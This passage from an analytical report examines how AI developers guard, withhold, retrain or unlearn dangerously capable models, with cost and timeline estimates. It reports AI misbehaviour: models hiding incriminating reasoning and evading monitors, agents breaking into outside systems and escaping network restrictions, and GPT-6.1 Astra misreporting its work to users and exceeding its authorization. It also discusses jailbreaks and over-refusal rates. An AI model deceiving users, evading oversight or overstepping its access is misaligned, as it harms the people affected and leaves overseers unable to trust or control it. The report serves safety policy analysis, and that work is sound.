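OpenAI also monitors Astra for harmful actions that no user requested. A system of classifiers reads the model's written reasoning and its actions, and can pause a task. For its internal training and evaluation, OpenAI estimates that such monitoring uses roughly 20% as much compute as the inference (the running of a trained model) that it monitors. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes the compute needed to monitor customers' use as significant too.

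This monitoring runs alongside the task, so Astra can do damage before the system intervenes. OpenAI also found that Astra is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to reveal incriminating information in its reasoning and could sometimes evade the monitors when testers told it to. OpenAI saw this mostly in tests designed to provoke it, but a safeguard that depends on reading a model's reasoning may weaken as models improve.

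### Tiered access

Safeguards strict enough to stop attackers also hinder defenders. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many defenders had faced high refusal rates on leading models. OpenAI responded with Daybreak, a program in which security organizations and individuals apply for looser safeguards. It has two tiers, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red.

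OpenAI's tests suggest that Daybreak Blue solves much of the problem. Under its settings, Astra completed all the tasks in finding, analysing and patching vulnerabilities, and its completion rate on authorized attack exercises rose from 7.4% to 76.9%. It fully completed only 3.5% of the arbitrary cyber requests in a separate test, so vetted users do not get an unguarded model. These are OpenAI's own figures, and they measure what the safeguards allow. The tests did not assess whether the company admits the right people.

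Biologists have a similar arrangement. OpenAI helps vetted life-science organizations with some research that it refuses to help the public with, and Anthropic exempts some users from its classifiers' restrictions. Any such scheme is vulnerable to criminals who steal trusted users' accounts. OpenAI lists compromised accounts among the threats it plans for, and individuals must turn on extra account security before using Daybreak Blue.

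### Protecting the weights

Someone who has copied the weights can use the model without any of these safeguards, so a developer who relies on the safeguards must also prevent theft. *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules* (Crouse, 2025) explains that one of Anthropic's measures limits how much data can leave the systems that hold the weights. Because the weights are a very large file, this limit would force a thief to copy them slowly, giving the developer more time to notice. OpenAI encrypts Astra's checkpoints and restricts who can access them.

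### Claude Opus 4

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a stricter set of protections than it had used for any earlier model. The previous level, ASL-2, included refusal training and defences against opportunistic theft. ASL-3 requires stronger protection against misuse, as well as security that can withstand sophisticated non-state attackers.

Anthropic applied the higher safety standard to Opus 4 because it had not ruled out that the model could give significant help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic explains that its policy requires this standard until the company has determined that a model is far enough below the hazard threshold. It released Claude Sonnet 4 at the same time under the lower standard, ASL-2.

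Anthropic began preparing its protections before it had a model that needed them. According to *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), Claude Sonnet 3.7 did not require them, but the company expected that a model in the near future might. Sharma and colleagues published their classifier method in January 2025, four months before the release of Claude Opus 4. Anthropic could therefore release Opus 4 with safeguards that were largely ready, instead of starting to build them after a worrying test result. The ASL-3 standard aims to make misuse harder and to prevent theft of the model's weights, and neither aim requires removing knowledge from the model.

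### ChatGPT agent

Two months later, OpenAI made a similar decision about ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and run code. It treated the agent as having High capability in biology, the level at which a model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe harm. Keren Gu, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said the company had no definitive evidence that the agent could do this but had activated the safeguards anyway (Fortune, 2025).

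The agent may not have been much more dangerous than the models OpenAI was already selling. *ChatGPT Agent*, a commentary on OpenAI's published tests, concludes that the agent performed similarly to o3 and other past models. The decision reflected caution about a capability that had been growing for some time. In June 2025, a month before the release, OpenAI had said it was preparing for models that would reach High in biology by strengthening safeguards and having outside experts do more testing.

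OpenAI released the agent in ChatGPT with refusal training, always-on classifiers, monitors that reason about suspicious content, and penalties for abusive accounts. The safeguards that *GPT Agent Is Standing By* quotes from OpenAI's announcement include neither retraining nor unlearning.

NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, praised OpenAI for acting before it had proof and for publishing in detail. But *ChatGPT Agent* objected that the company had not said whether it met its own security standard for a High model, and that outsiders could hardly disprove a claim that it did.

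### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI had much stronger evidence that Astra was dangerous. A laboratory can safely carry out a complete cyberattack on its own computers, which it can't do with a biological attack. OpenAI's experts gave Astra the source code of a widely used browser and told it to find a way to break in, without offering any ideas of their own. After 29 hours it had a working attack on a version that lacked some protections, and after another 12 hours it had one for the official release. It also broke into a hardened operating system within 12 hours.

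Other evidence was weaker. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a public test of turning known flaws into attacks, but OpenAI suspects that the model learned about some of those flaws in training. Irregular, an outside security laboratory, found that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges in one suite, against 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. OpenAI therefore relied heavily on its own expert tests when it judged that Astra had reached Critical.

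OpenAI said on August 7, 2026 that it could not rule out Critical capability. It confirmed the rating on September 1 and began the release on September 3. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says the company delayed parts of the model's development and release while it strengthened the safeguards. OpenAI had already been building up its cyber safeguards since February, when it released the first model it treated as High in that field.

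Astra's general release had the strictest safeguards. A small group of testers was the first to get access for advanced security work, and Daybreak Blue users were to follow. OpenAI warned that the safeguards might slow or stop legitimate tasks, including some unrelated to security, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). By the end of September, Astra was also running dots, a line of always-on agents.

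Four OpenAI posts about Astra from August 7 to September 3 mention neither retraining on filtered data nor unlearning. *Path to Astra* mentions changes to pretraining, but these were meant to make the model behave better. OpenAI may have had little choice but to keep the model's skill at finding software flaws, since removing it would probably also have weakened the programming ability that customers pay for.

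Outside groups tested both the model and its safeguards, though their results come from OpenAI's system card. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, found that the guarded Astra refused 82.9% of the requests it should refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It also answered 95.3% of the harmless requests, down from 99%. Four private testing companies found no cyber or biology jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for severity. But OpenAI's own testers, who could see the model's reasoning and the safeguards' internal rules, found new jailbreaks that produced help with exploits, and the company took measures against them. One part of this automated testing used an estimated 200,000 hours on A100-class graphics processors.

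### Whether costly and detectable misuse is safe enough

Critics object that anyone who gets past the safeguards has the full dangerous capability. A simple mistake can also open a gap in the safeguards. In the test by Sharma and colleagues, a programming error let users receive up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged an answer, and because of this one tester briefly appeared to have a universal jailbreak.

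Developers do not claim that their safeguards are unbreakable. OpenAI considers it likely that some universal jailbreaks will exist for any model of this kind, and aims to ensure that finding one takes "considerable time and effort". For biology, the company argues that one leaked answer matters little because an attacker would need repeated help with problems specific to the project. Each request gives the classifiers another chance to block the answer and the monitoring another chance to detect the attacker.

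Sharma and colleagues make the same point with a simple calculation. Suppose building a weapon takes N steps and an attacker gets a detailed answer about each with probability p. If the steps are independent, the probability of getting all the answers is pᴺ. Their most successful tester got detailed answers to six of ten questions, and with p = 0.6 and N = 10 the probability is about 0.6%. The real chance is probably higher, because an attacker can try again, use partial answers or look up a missing step elsewhere. The researchers offer the calculation only as an illustration, but it shows why developers worry most about universal jailbreaks, which would bring p close to 1.

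The developers' case is stronger because they can detect repeated attacks. The testers of Anthropic's final system needed 198,000 attempts to find one serious weakness, and a real attacker who triggered that many alarms would probably lose the account. Attackers can spread their requests over many accounts, so OpenAI also looks for patterns across accounts.

The argument is weaker for cyberattacks. An attacker who gets a working exploit from the model can reuse it without the model's help, even after their account is banned. Safeguards therefore have to stop the model before it finishes the exploit. Astra can take a day or more to develop one, which gives monitors some time to act.

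## The case for withholding the model

A developer may have good reason to doubt that its deployment safeguards work. For example, outside experts found a universal jailbreak in one version of Anthropic's classifiers, although a bounty program had found none. A developer who withholds the model doesn't have to settle such doubts, because customers can't misuse a model they can't access. This protection begins on the day of the decision and requires no new research or training.

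The doubts are greatest for the most capable models. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, argues that nobody yet knows, even in theory, how to make a convincing case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, cites more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside the two companies, who say the best unreleased models are hard to contain in tests and that some hide their reasoning or write a misleading version of it for the monitors. These sources are anonymous and, as Inc. Russia points out, outsiders can't assess the danger while the models stay secret. But if the sources are right, another classifier won't solve the problem, and withholding is the only remedy a developer can apply immediately.

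Withholding also keeps the other remedies available. A developer can release a withheld model later, but can't recall weights that people have downloaded or an exploit that a hosted model has written for a customer. While the model is withheld, the developer can run more tests, which is especially useful if the first ones failed to rule out the danger but didn't confirm it. It can also try unlearning, improve its classifiers or start retraining on filtered data.

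### From a short delay to deleting the weights

Developers and journalists use "withholding" for several quite different decisions.

| Form | Who can use the model | Main risks that remain |
|---|---|---|
| Delay | The developer's staff, then the public | Theft and internal harm during the wait, misuse after release |
| Release to a few partners | Staff and approved organizations | Theft, internal harm, misuse by partners or through their stolen accounts |
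| Internal use only | Staff and the developer's own AI agents | Theft and internal harm |
| Permanent shelving | Nobody, but the weights remain in storage | Theft, or a later decision to use the model |
| Deletion of the weights | Nobody | Someone trains a similar model again |

Deletion is the only option that leaves no weights to steal, but the developer has to delete far more than the final version. The base model and many checkpoints also contain the hazardous knowledge, and a thief could turn one of them into a usable assistant with comparatively little further training. Deleting the weights also wouldn't protect the developer's methods. Westover warns that bad actors could steal a company's algorithmic discoveries and use them harmfully even if the company never built a dangerous model. Deletion also hinders safety work, because the developer can no longer try unlearning on the model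 or study what went wrong.

Shelving the model avoids that drawback, but someone may still want to steal its weights. Anthropic evidently takes this risk seriously. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying that the company delayed pretraining its next model mainly to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights.

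Internal use is attractive because the developer can publish what the model produces without giving anyone the model. Mills reports that an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers, and that an unreleased OpenAI model helped generate proofs for hundreds of other problems. Some people see this as a lasting arrangement, in which the strongest models stay inside the companies and outsiders benefit through products for science, mathematics and business.

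### Harm from models that nobody released

That arrangement would leave in place the conditions behind some of the worst incidents of 2026. In July, hundreds of OpenAI's agents working on an internal cybersecurity test broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Many of the publicly known incidents of this kind involved models that OpenAI never meant to release, according to a Wall Street Journal report carried by Mint, so withholding them from customers could not have prevented the harm.

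People affected by an internal model's misbehavior may not learn of it promptly. OpenAI's models also accessed four Australian government websites without authorization during internal training and evaluation. The Korea Times' *OpenAI scraps release of new model over safety concerns* reports that a breach took place in June, but that Australia was notified only in September, in an email to a public mailbox. Because an internal model has no public customers to complain when it misbehaves, outsiders depend on the developer to notice the problem and report it.

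An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." A developer that keeps using a withheld model therefore needs many of the protections that a release would require, including monitoring, limits on access and security for the weights. OpenAI has introduced Control Room, which Inc. Russia describes as a system for monitoring the computing jobs that models run inside the company and stopping them quickly if a threat appears.

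Anthropic has also said that for 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use the model for research aimed at making future models more capable. The rule is meant to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better successors without human involvement. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that alignment, security and safety research are exempt and that Anthropic itself decides which research counts. The rule also would not prevent an agent from breaking out of a test on the first day.

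### GPT-6.1 Astra

GPT-6.1 Astra is a prominent recent example of a withheld model, but OpenAI did not withhold it because of a dangerous capability. The company had planned to launch it in October 2026 as the successor to GPT-6 Astra. Stanciuc (2026) explains in *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests* that the model was to power ChatGPT and OpenAI's coding tool, Codex. It was better than earlier models at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without human help. On September 28, the day before its annual developer conference, OpenAI announced that it would not release the model.

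In internal tests, the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and worse at staying within its authorization. It did not always tell users truthfully what it had and had not done. It also continued tasks without asking the user and sometimes turned to outside tools and services when this might be unsafe. OpenAI had recently advertised GPT-6 Astra as better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorization, and the new model reversed that progress.

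In a statement in CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*, Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off for developers between keeping a model within its scope and avoiding "laziness", meaning that it gives up when a task becomes difficult. GPT-6.1 Astra was less lazy than earlier models. OpenAI may have caused the model to go beyond what the user had permitted by training it to be persistent, but this is a guess because OpenAI still had to investigate the cause.

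Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* reports that the company planned to keep the same base model for later versions of GPT-6, look for the root cause of the deception, and use reinforcement learning to reward the correct behaviour. OpenAI therefore gave up a launch but kept the pretrained model. This plan is sensible for bad behaviour that may have come from post-training, but it would be a poor one for hazardous knowledge of virology, which would already be in the base model. Further reinforcement learning would probably only train the model not to reveal that knowledge.

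Reports differ on whether OpenAI cancelled the model's release or delayed it. The Wall Street Journal wrote that OpenAI was scrapping the release, while NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026) called it a delay. According to Inc. Russia, OpenAI itself spoke of a delay on November 18 and said it had needed more time to bring the model up to its internal standards. Either description will fit if OpenAI later releases a retrained model built on the same base.

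The cancellation was separate from a pause in training that OpenAI had announced a few days earlier. In that case, an agent got through a gap in the company's internet restrictions and queried a public chatbot. New monitoring flagged this within 15 minutes, and OpenAI stopped training its most capable models, which did not include GPT-6.1 Astra.

OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra because the model was deceptive and acted beyond its authorization, not because it crossed a hazard threshold. The case shows that a large developer will cancel a planned launch because of its own tests, even under commercial pressure. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures* notes that Anthropic launched Sonnet 5.5 on the same day. But the case doesn't show that OpenAI would withhold a well-behaved model because criminals might misuse it. Less than four weeks earlier, the company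 had released GPT-6 Astra behind safeguards after rating its cyber capability Critical. The two decisions suggest that OpenAI releases dangerously capable models behind safeguards but withholds models it can't trust to follow instructions. The Journal's report gives no test scores, so readers can't tell how far GPT-6.1 Astra fell short or whether a slightly better result would have been enough.

### Models held back for what they could do

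Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview is a better example of hazardous capability limiting a release. In 2026, the company made the model available only to selected organizations because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Tech Trenches quotes an October post in which Amodei wrote that the company had held Mythos back from February to June and had probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead".

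The closest match to the decision a developer faces after a bad hazard test came in November. Entrepreneur's *Anthropic CEO Says the Company Is Holding Back New AI Models* reports that Anthropic had postponed some launches because its safeguards were not strong enough to prevent potential misuse. Tech Trenches says the general release of some newer models is on hold until the classifiers that detect misuse improve. Anthropic is therefore withholding the models until it can guard them, and does not appear to be using the time to remove the capability.

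Anthropic kept releasing some models. It released Claude Opus 5.5 in September, and updated versions of Fable and Mythos on November 9. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* mentions both the pause and the continuing updates. The six-week delay to pretraining is a separate measure that holds back a model that does not yet exist. Amodei says no safety or security incident prompted the delay.

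These accounts come largely from Anthropic, and Tech Trenches asks how anyone outside the company could confirm them. Nobody outside saw the original date for pretraining, and Anthropic decides for itself when its security is good enough to start. The blog concedes that the pretraining delay has some support, because Anthropic mentioned it in the prospectus for its stock market listing, where a false statement carries legal risk. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, writes that the company sometimes does the right thing to its own detriment and sometimes doesn't, and that circumstances sometimes compel its choices in ways that are hard to see.

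Independent observers inside the company could settle part of this dispute. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, says that Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, outsiders who get access similar to an employee's. These evaluators could see whether the company was holding back a finished model because it needed better classifiers or because the model wasn't ready to sell.

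### What a developer must do after a model crosses a threshold

Developers wrote most of the rules that apply when a model crosses a danger threshold. OpenAI's framework requires the company to withhold a model rated High if it lacks adequate safeguards. For a model rated Critical, the framework also requires safeguards during the company's own work on it, so withholding it from customers is not enough to comply.

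The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025), which developers sign voluntarily, covers development, release and use. Here too the developer makes the initial judgement of whether the model's systemic risks are acceptable, and it agrees to proceed only if they are. Otherwise it has to reduce the risks first, for example by adding safeguards, restricting access or withdrawing the model from the market.

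Anthropic used to make a stronger promise, to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. It dropped that pledge because of competition in version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect in February 2026, and no longer undertakes to pause if it lacks a significant lead over its rivals. Such a lead is rare. Amodei writes that the leading American companies are seldom more than a few months apart, so the old promise has lapsed in Anthropic's usual situation. Tech Trenches similarly complained that an Anthropic pledge to slow down only if every rival did the same "never has to be kept".

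Amodei now wants legislation that would require developers to assess the risks of their models, including those they use only internally, and to submit to testing by government agencies or other outside bodies. His proposals would also extend the 14-day waiting period to between 60 and 90 days for all frontier developers. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed that the largest companies agree in advance on a capability level beyond which further progress would require additional assurances of safety. No binding industry-wide agreement exists, according to Inc. Russia. Florida's attorney general has asked a court to stop OpenAI from training new models without independent oversight.

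Westover doubts that a duty to withhold would work even if it were law. Under one popular proposal, a company must convince outside auditors that a model is safe to deploy, and must halt development until it has addressed their concerns. Since nobody knows what a convincing argument would look like, he expects the auditors to rely on unprincipled judgements under heavy pressure to approve. The company could then continue dangerous work with official approval. He also compares the plan to braking only when a car gets near a cliff, because by the time a finished model fails its test, the developer has already built something that people can steal or that can cause harm inside the company.

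### If rivals release a similar model anyway

Withholding a model for a few months can be worthwhile even if another company will soon sell one with the same dangerous capability. Withholding then only postpones the misuse, and the more cautious company loses customers in the meantime. This is a reasonable objection among the leading American companies, because their models are so close in capability. But security workers with early access can use the time to find and fix software flaws before attackers get a similar model. The developer can also use it to finish its classifiers. Anthropic withheld Mythos for about four months, and a developer whose classifiers are nearly ready may need no longer than that.

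A few months would be of little use if adequate safeguards were many years away. Lifland (2026) argues in *Reacting to Dario’s "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that making the risks from AI very small would take many years of slower development. Since America's lead over China is much shorter than that, he thinks an international agreement is probably necessary. He is mainly concerned with controlling superintelligent systems, which is harder than stopping a customer from getting help with a virus, so his estimate does not transfer directly to misuse. But the same reasoning applies to any hazard for which nobody expects a good safeguard soon.

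Competition from China may be a weaker reason to release a model than it appears. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* argues that Chinese developers depend heavily on learning from American models. It cites an estimate that the top American laboratories have about 16 times as much computing power, which should give them a lead of roughly 13 months. Chinese developers recover about 6.5 months by distilling American models. That leaves a gap of 6.5 months, close to the average of about seven that the research organization Epoch has measured.

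If American companies held every new model for an extra six months, Chinese developers would have to keep learning from older ones and would lose roughly six months of new material. The balance between the two countries might therefore change little, and according to ChinaTalk, the true American lead might even grow.

The estimate is rough, and its author admits the evidence on distillation is scarce. Chinese developers also learn from published research, stolen secrets and data sets that become cheaper with time, and delaying the release of models would not cut off all of these. Anthropic says it has already reduced the data that distillers harvest by 90–99%, partly by hiding its models' full reasoning. If these measures keep working, Chinese developers would lose less from a delay than the estimate assumes, though they would also already find it harder to keep up.

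The argument also assumes that the American companies all hold back. If only one does, Chinese developers can learn from its competitors' latest models, and its American customers can switch to those models. Amodei answers that careful behaviour spreads, because other companies copy the practices that attract good employees and customers. He calls this a "Race to the Top" and says it works best for a company that is ahead. Mowshowitz replies that trying to stay ahead also encourages everyone else to build dangerous systems faster.

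## What each remedy costs in compute, money and time

Withholding a dangerous model gives its developer time to fix it. How long the fix takes and how much it costs depend on the method and the size of the model. Retraining a small research model takes about five days and costs about $31,000. Retraining a frontier model probably takes months and could cost more than a billion dollars. Unlearning costs almost nothing for a model of either size.

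### One scale for every remedy

O'Brien and colleagues published unusually full accounts of their training runs. They start from a standard formula for training compute,

C = k × P × D,

where P is the number of weights and D the number of training tokens. The constant k is usually about 6, because running a token through the network takes about two operations per weight and learning from it takes about four more. Their own runs needed 8.32, mainly because they saved memory by discarding intermediate results and computing them again. One model therefore took

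C = 8.32 × (6.86 × 10⁹) × (5.50 × 10¹¹) ≈ 3.14 × 10²² FLOP.

The training used H100s, Nvidia processors built for AI, each of which performed 558 trillion operations per second. At that speed, one run takes 15,632 GPU-hours (hours of work by a single processor), or about five days on 128 processors.

Their most compute-intensive filter, which used both keywords and the classifier throughout, took 2.62 × 10²⁰ FLOP. The table shows each remedy on a scale where retraining is 100 units. The row for ordinary unlearning is based on using the largest forget and retain sets from the comparison by Che and colleagues, about 1.6 million tokens, on this model.

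| Step | Arithmetic | Units |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining | 3.14 × 10²² FLOP | 100 |
| Filtering, costliest version | 2.62 × 10²⁰ ÷ 3.14 × 10²² | 0.83 |
| Filtering, classifier in mid-training only | 1.92 × 10²⁰ ÷ 3.14 × 10²² | 0.61 |
| Repeating mid-training only | 50 billion ÷ 550 billion tokens | 9.1 |
| UNDO at its strongest, counting the student | 60–80% of retraining's steps | 60–80 |
| UNDO at its strongest, counting the teacher too | the same × 4/3 | 80–107 |
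| Ordinary unlearning, one pass | 1.6 million ÷ 550 billion tokens | 0.0003 |
| The largest fine-tuning attack | 305 million ÷ 550 billion tokens | 0.055 |

The rows for retraining and filtering are based on what O'Brien and colleagues reported. The other rows are estimates that assume training on a token takes the same amount of compute at every stage.

UNDO, which repairs a deliberately damaged copy of an unlearned model, saves less compute than its published figure suggests. Lee and colleagues report that it takes 60–80% as much compute as retraining on filtered data, but they count only the training steps of the damaged copy (the student). Running the unlearned model (the teacher) adds about a third, so at the upper end UNDO would take slightly more compute than retraining. The figure also comes from very small models, so applying it to one with 6.9 billion weights is an extrapolation.

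The attack took 17 hours on two H200s, or 34 GPU-hours. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) prices the H100, an older Nvidia chip, at $2 an hour, and at that rate the attack would cost $68. An attacker with enough relevant text could easily afford a run a hundred times longer, at about $7,000.

The 0.83% figure counts operations, so it understates the hardware time that filtering took. The filter ran on 80 H100s for a day and a half, or 2,880 GPU-hours, which is 18% of the GPU-hours that training took. Small classifiers use only part of a large chip's capacity, and the chips may also have sat idle while CPUs matched keywords, which the FLOP total leaves out. The difference hardly matters in money for a model of this size, because 2,880 hours at $2 each cost less than $6,000. But a developer planning a schedule should allow for the day and a half.

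Preparing the filter took about 70% of its total compute, and a developer can reuse that work to filter a second data set for the same hazard. Running the finished filter took only 7.7 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, or 0.25 units.

The contract for all of the project's pretraining runs was $476,000. At $2 per GPU-hour, that would pay for about 15 complete runs. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), which closely followed the same set-up, gives a similar price for a single model, about 20,000 GPU-hours and $35,000, including post-training.

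### From research models to the frontier

Few developers publish how much compute or money a training run took, and those who do mostly build open models. *EngGPT2* (2026) reports about 250,000 GPU-hours and €500,000 for all its stages. *Apertus* (2025) puts training a 70-billion-weight model at around 6 million GPU-hours, not counting failures and downtime, and estimates that a repeat would realistically take 90 days on 4,096 chips. The largest run known to Epoch AI, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, about 16,000 times as much as one of O'Brien and colleagues' models.

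| Model | Compute (FLOP) | GPU-hours | Price | Basis of the price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues, 6.9 billion weights | 3.14 × 10²² | 15,632 | $31,000 | Calculated at $2 an hour |
| *EngGPT2* | 5.7 × 10²² | 250,000 | €500,000 | Developer's estimate at €2 an hour |
| Olmo 3, 32 billion weights | 1.1 × 10²⁴ (calculated) | 1.4 million | $2.75 million | Developer's estimate at $2 an hour |
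| *Apertus*, 70 billion weights | 6.74 × 10²⁴ | 6–8.8 million | $12–18 million | Calculated at $2 an hour |
| Grok 4 | 5 × 10²⁶ | 250–630 million | $0.5–1.3 billion | Extrapolated |

The range for Grok 4 is its compute multiplied by two prices per operation, O'Brien and colleagues' at the low end and Olmo 3's at the high end. Even this range may be too narrow. Each operation in EngGPT2's training cost almost nine times what O'Brien and colleagues would have paid, because the training ran on older chips and used them less efficiently.

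A separate estimate supports the lower part of the range. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* charts Epoch's cost estimates to July 2026, in which the most expensive runs cost hundreds of millions of dollars, roughly ten times as much as GPT-4. Those estimates include energy and a share of the hardware's cost, based on how much of its working life the run uses. The total is usually less than the cost of renting the same chips.

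Filtering should become relatively cheaper as models grow. The cost of classifying a token depends on the size of the classifier, while the cost of learning from it depends on the size of the model. O'Brien and colleagues' classifier has about 395 million weights. Had they run it on every token instead of only on documents that the keyword list flagged, it would have taken

(2 × 0.395 billion) ÷ (8.32 × 6.86 billion) ≈ 1.4%

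of training compute. For a model with 70 billion weights and k = 6, the same calculation gives about 0.2%. Rathi and Radford also found that small classifiers trained for one subject can do better than larger general ones. Nobody has shown, however, that a classifier of this size is accurate enough to filter a frontier model's data. A developer who needed a classifier ten times larger would lose most of the saving.

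### The final run and the research behind it

Repeating a final training run costs much less than a company's whole research budget. Denain and Wu (2026) estimate in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, and that 9.6% of it went to the final runs of released models. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data and models that the company never released. Final runs accounted for 22.6% of this spending at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai, two smaller Chinese developers that disclosed their compute spending before going public.

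A developer who retrains has already paid for most of the research, because the architecture, learning rates and data mixture are known and only the filter is new. The remaining cost is the final run, plus some experiments to check that the filter works.

Anthropic's final training runs, for all its models together, may have cost roughly $0.6 billion to $1.3 billion in the first half of 2026. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, the company spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in those six months, of which an estimated $5.93 billion or more went to training, research and internal use. The range assumes that final runs took between 9.6% and 22.6% of that $5.93 billion, as at the other three companies. It is a rough guess, because the $5.93 billion is itself an estimate and the filing doesn't split spending by model or between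 training and research.

When chips are scarce, their price also understates what a developer gives up by using them to retrain a model. Anthropic says its customers have consistently wanted more compute than it had. If it took chips from customers to retrain an old model, it would lose their business. In the first half of 2026 it earned $16.3 billion from $2.4 billion of compute for serving customers, or almost $7 per dollar spent. The last few chips surely earn less than that average, and the company would be more likely to take chips from research, which would delay its next model.

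None of these figures include salaries. The prices for the open models cover only the chips, and Denain and Wu's estimates cover only compute. Retraining needs fewer researchers than the original training did, but engineers still have to keep thousands of chips running for months.

### What retraining repeats besides pretraining

Ettinger and colleagues report that Olmo 3 took about 56 days from the start of training to the evaluation of the first finished version, on a cluster that grew from 512 to 1,024 H100 GPUs.

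| Stage | Time |
|---|---|
| Pretraining on 5.5 trillion tokens | 9.5 days on 512 chips, then 35 days on 1,024 |
| Mid-training, two parallel runs of 100 billion tokens | about 1.5 days |
| Training on long documents | about 1 day |
| Post-training | about 9 days |

The developer has to repeat all the stages after pretraining, because each one adjusts the weights that the previous stage produced. The developer can reuse most of the data for these stages, but should filter it too. Ettinger and colleagues ran each stage of post-training several times to find good settings, and a developer repeating the stages could skip some of these trials.

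Post-training's share of total training varies by model. It took 16% of Olmo 3's calendar time but only 1.6% of EngGPT2's GPU-hours. A frontier agent that learns to use software through reinforcement learning probably needs a larger share than either. Reinforcement learning also uses chips inefficiently, since the model spends much of the time generating attempts for the developer to score. Denain and Wu assume it uses well under half as much of a chip's capacity as pretraining does.

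If the hazardous text entered the training data late, the developer can keep the pretraining and redo only what follows. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026), a study of how to give models a better character, measured the compute needed for such a restart. Training a model with 3 billion weights took 6,300 GPU-hours, and redoing the last part from a saved checkpoint took 1,900, or 30 units on the scale above. For a smaller model, the restart took 28 units. The researchers attribute much of this to wasteful packing of the data. Other projects devote less to mid-training, with 9 units for O'Brien and colleagues and about 2 for each of Olmo 3's two runs, measured by tokens.

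The developer also has to repeat the hazard tests, look for new jailbreaks, and retrain any linear probe that reads the model's activations, because a new network represents things differently. OpenAI used an estimated 200,000 GPU-hours for one part of its tests of Astra's safeguards, about 13 times what O'Brien and colleagues needed to train a model, though on older chips.

### A timetable for each remedy

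Olmo 3 is the best basis for a timetable because its developers measured calendar time, including crashes and restarts. If all 1,024 chips had been available from the first day, pretraining would have taken about 40 days and the whole training sequence about 51. Filtering ten times as many tokens as O'Brien and colleagues did, at the speed they achieved, would take another day or two on the same cluster.

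For frontier models, training time can only be estimated from a trend. Epoch AI finds that training time for frontier language models has grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020. It expects training runs to reach 8.6 months around May 2027, with a 90% interval from August 2025 to September 2029. Counting back from May 2027 at the same growth rate gives a little over seven months for a run in late 2026.

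| Remedy | Model like Olmo 3 | Frontier model |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining on filtered data | 52–58 days | About 7 months or more |
| UNDO at its strongest | 32–51 days | 6–8 months |
| Restarting pretraining 40% of the way through | About 35 days | 4–5 months |
| Repeating mid-training and what follows | About 12 days | Weeks |
| Ordinary unlearning | Under an hour | Hours |
| Guarding | No delay if safeguards are ready | No delay to about 4 months |
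| Withholding | Immediate, for as long as the developer chooses | The same |

Only the components of the Olmo 3 schedule are measured figures. The UNDO row is extrapolated from results on tiny models. It includes up to nine days for post-training because nobody has shown whether distillation would pass on the assistant training to the student model along with the knowledge. The unlearning figure is based on 1.6 million tokens and a reasonably efficient chip. The frontier column applies the same proportions to Epoch's trend, and a developer with an unusually large cluster could finish sooner.

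The entries for guarding come from three releases. Claude Opus 4's safeguards were largely ready in advance, Astra took 27 days from OpenAI's first warning, and Mythos took about four months. Safeguards also cost money for as long as the model is in use, whereas a developer pays for retraining once.

These times exclude a new round of hazard testing. No frontier developer appears to have published a standard duration for that testing, the price of filtering its own data, the cost of retraining a model that failed a hazard test, or a trial of unlearning on a frontier model. Retesting matters most for unlearning. The unlearning run takes less than an hour, but a responsible developer would then spend days or weeks attacking the result, and recent experience suggests that the attacks would succeed.

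### The price of arriving late

On Epoch's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single score, the top model kept its place for a median of about seven weeks between February 2024 and June 2026. Even retraining Olmo 3 would take longer, at 52 to 58 days. If a frontier developer spent seven months retraining, the top model would be replaced about four times in that period at the same rate.

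By then the retrained model might be no better than models anyone can download. O'Brien and colleagues cite estimates from 2024 that open-weight models trail closed ones by six to twelve months. If that gap still holds, a closed model that led the field when it failed its test would have open-weight rivals of similar ability by the time it was released seven months later. This also weakens the safety case for retraining, since some of those rivals may have the capability that the developer removed.

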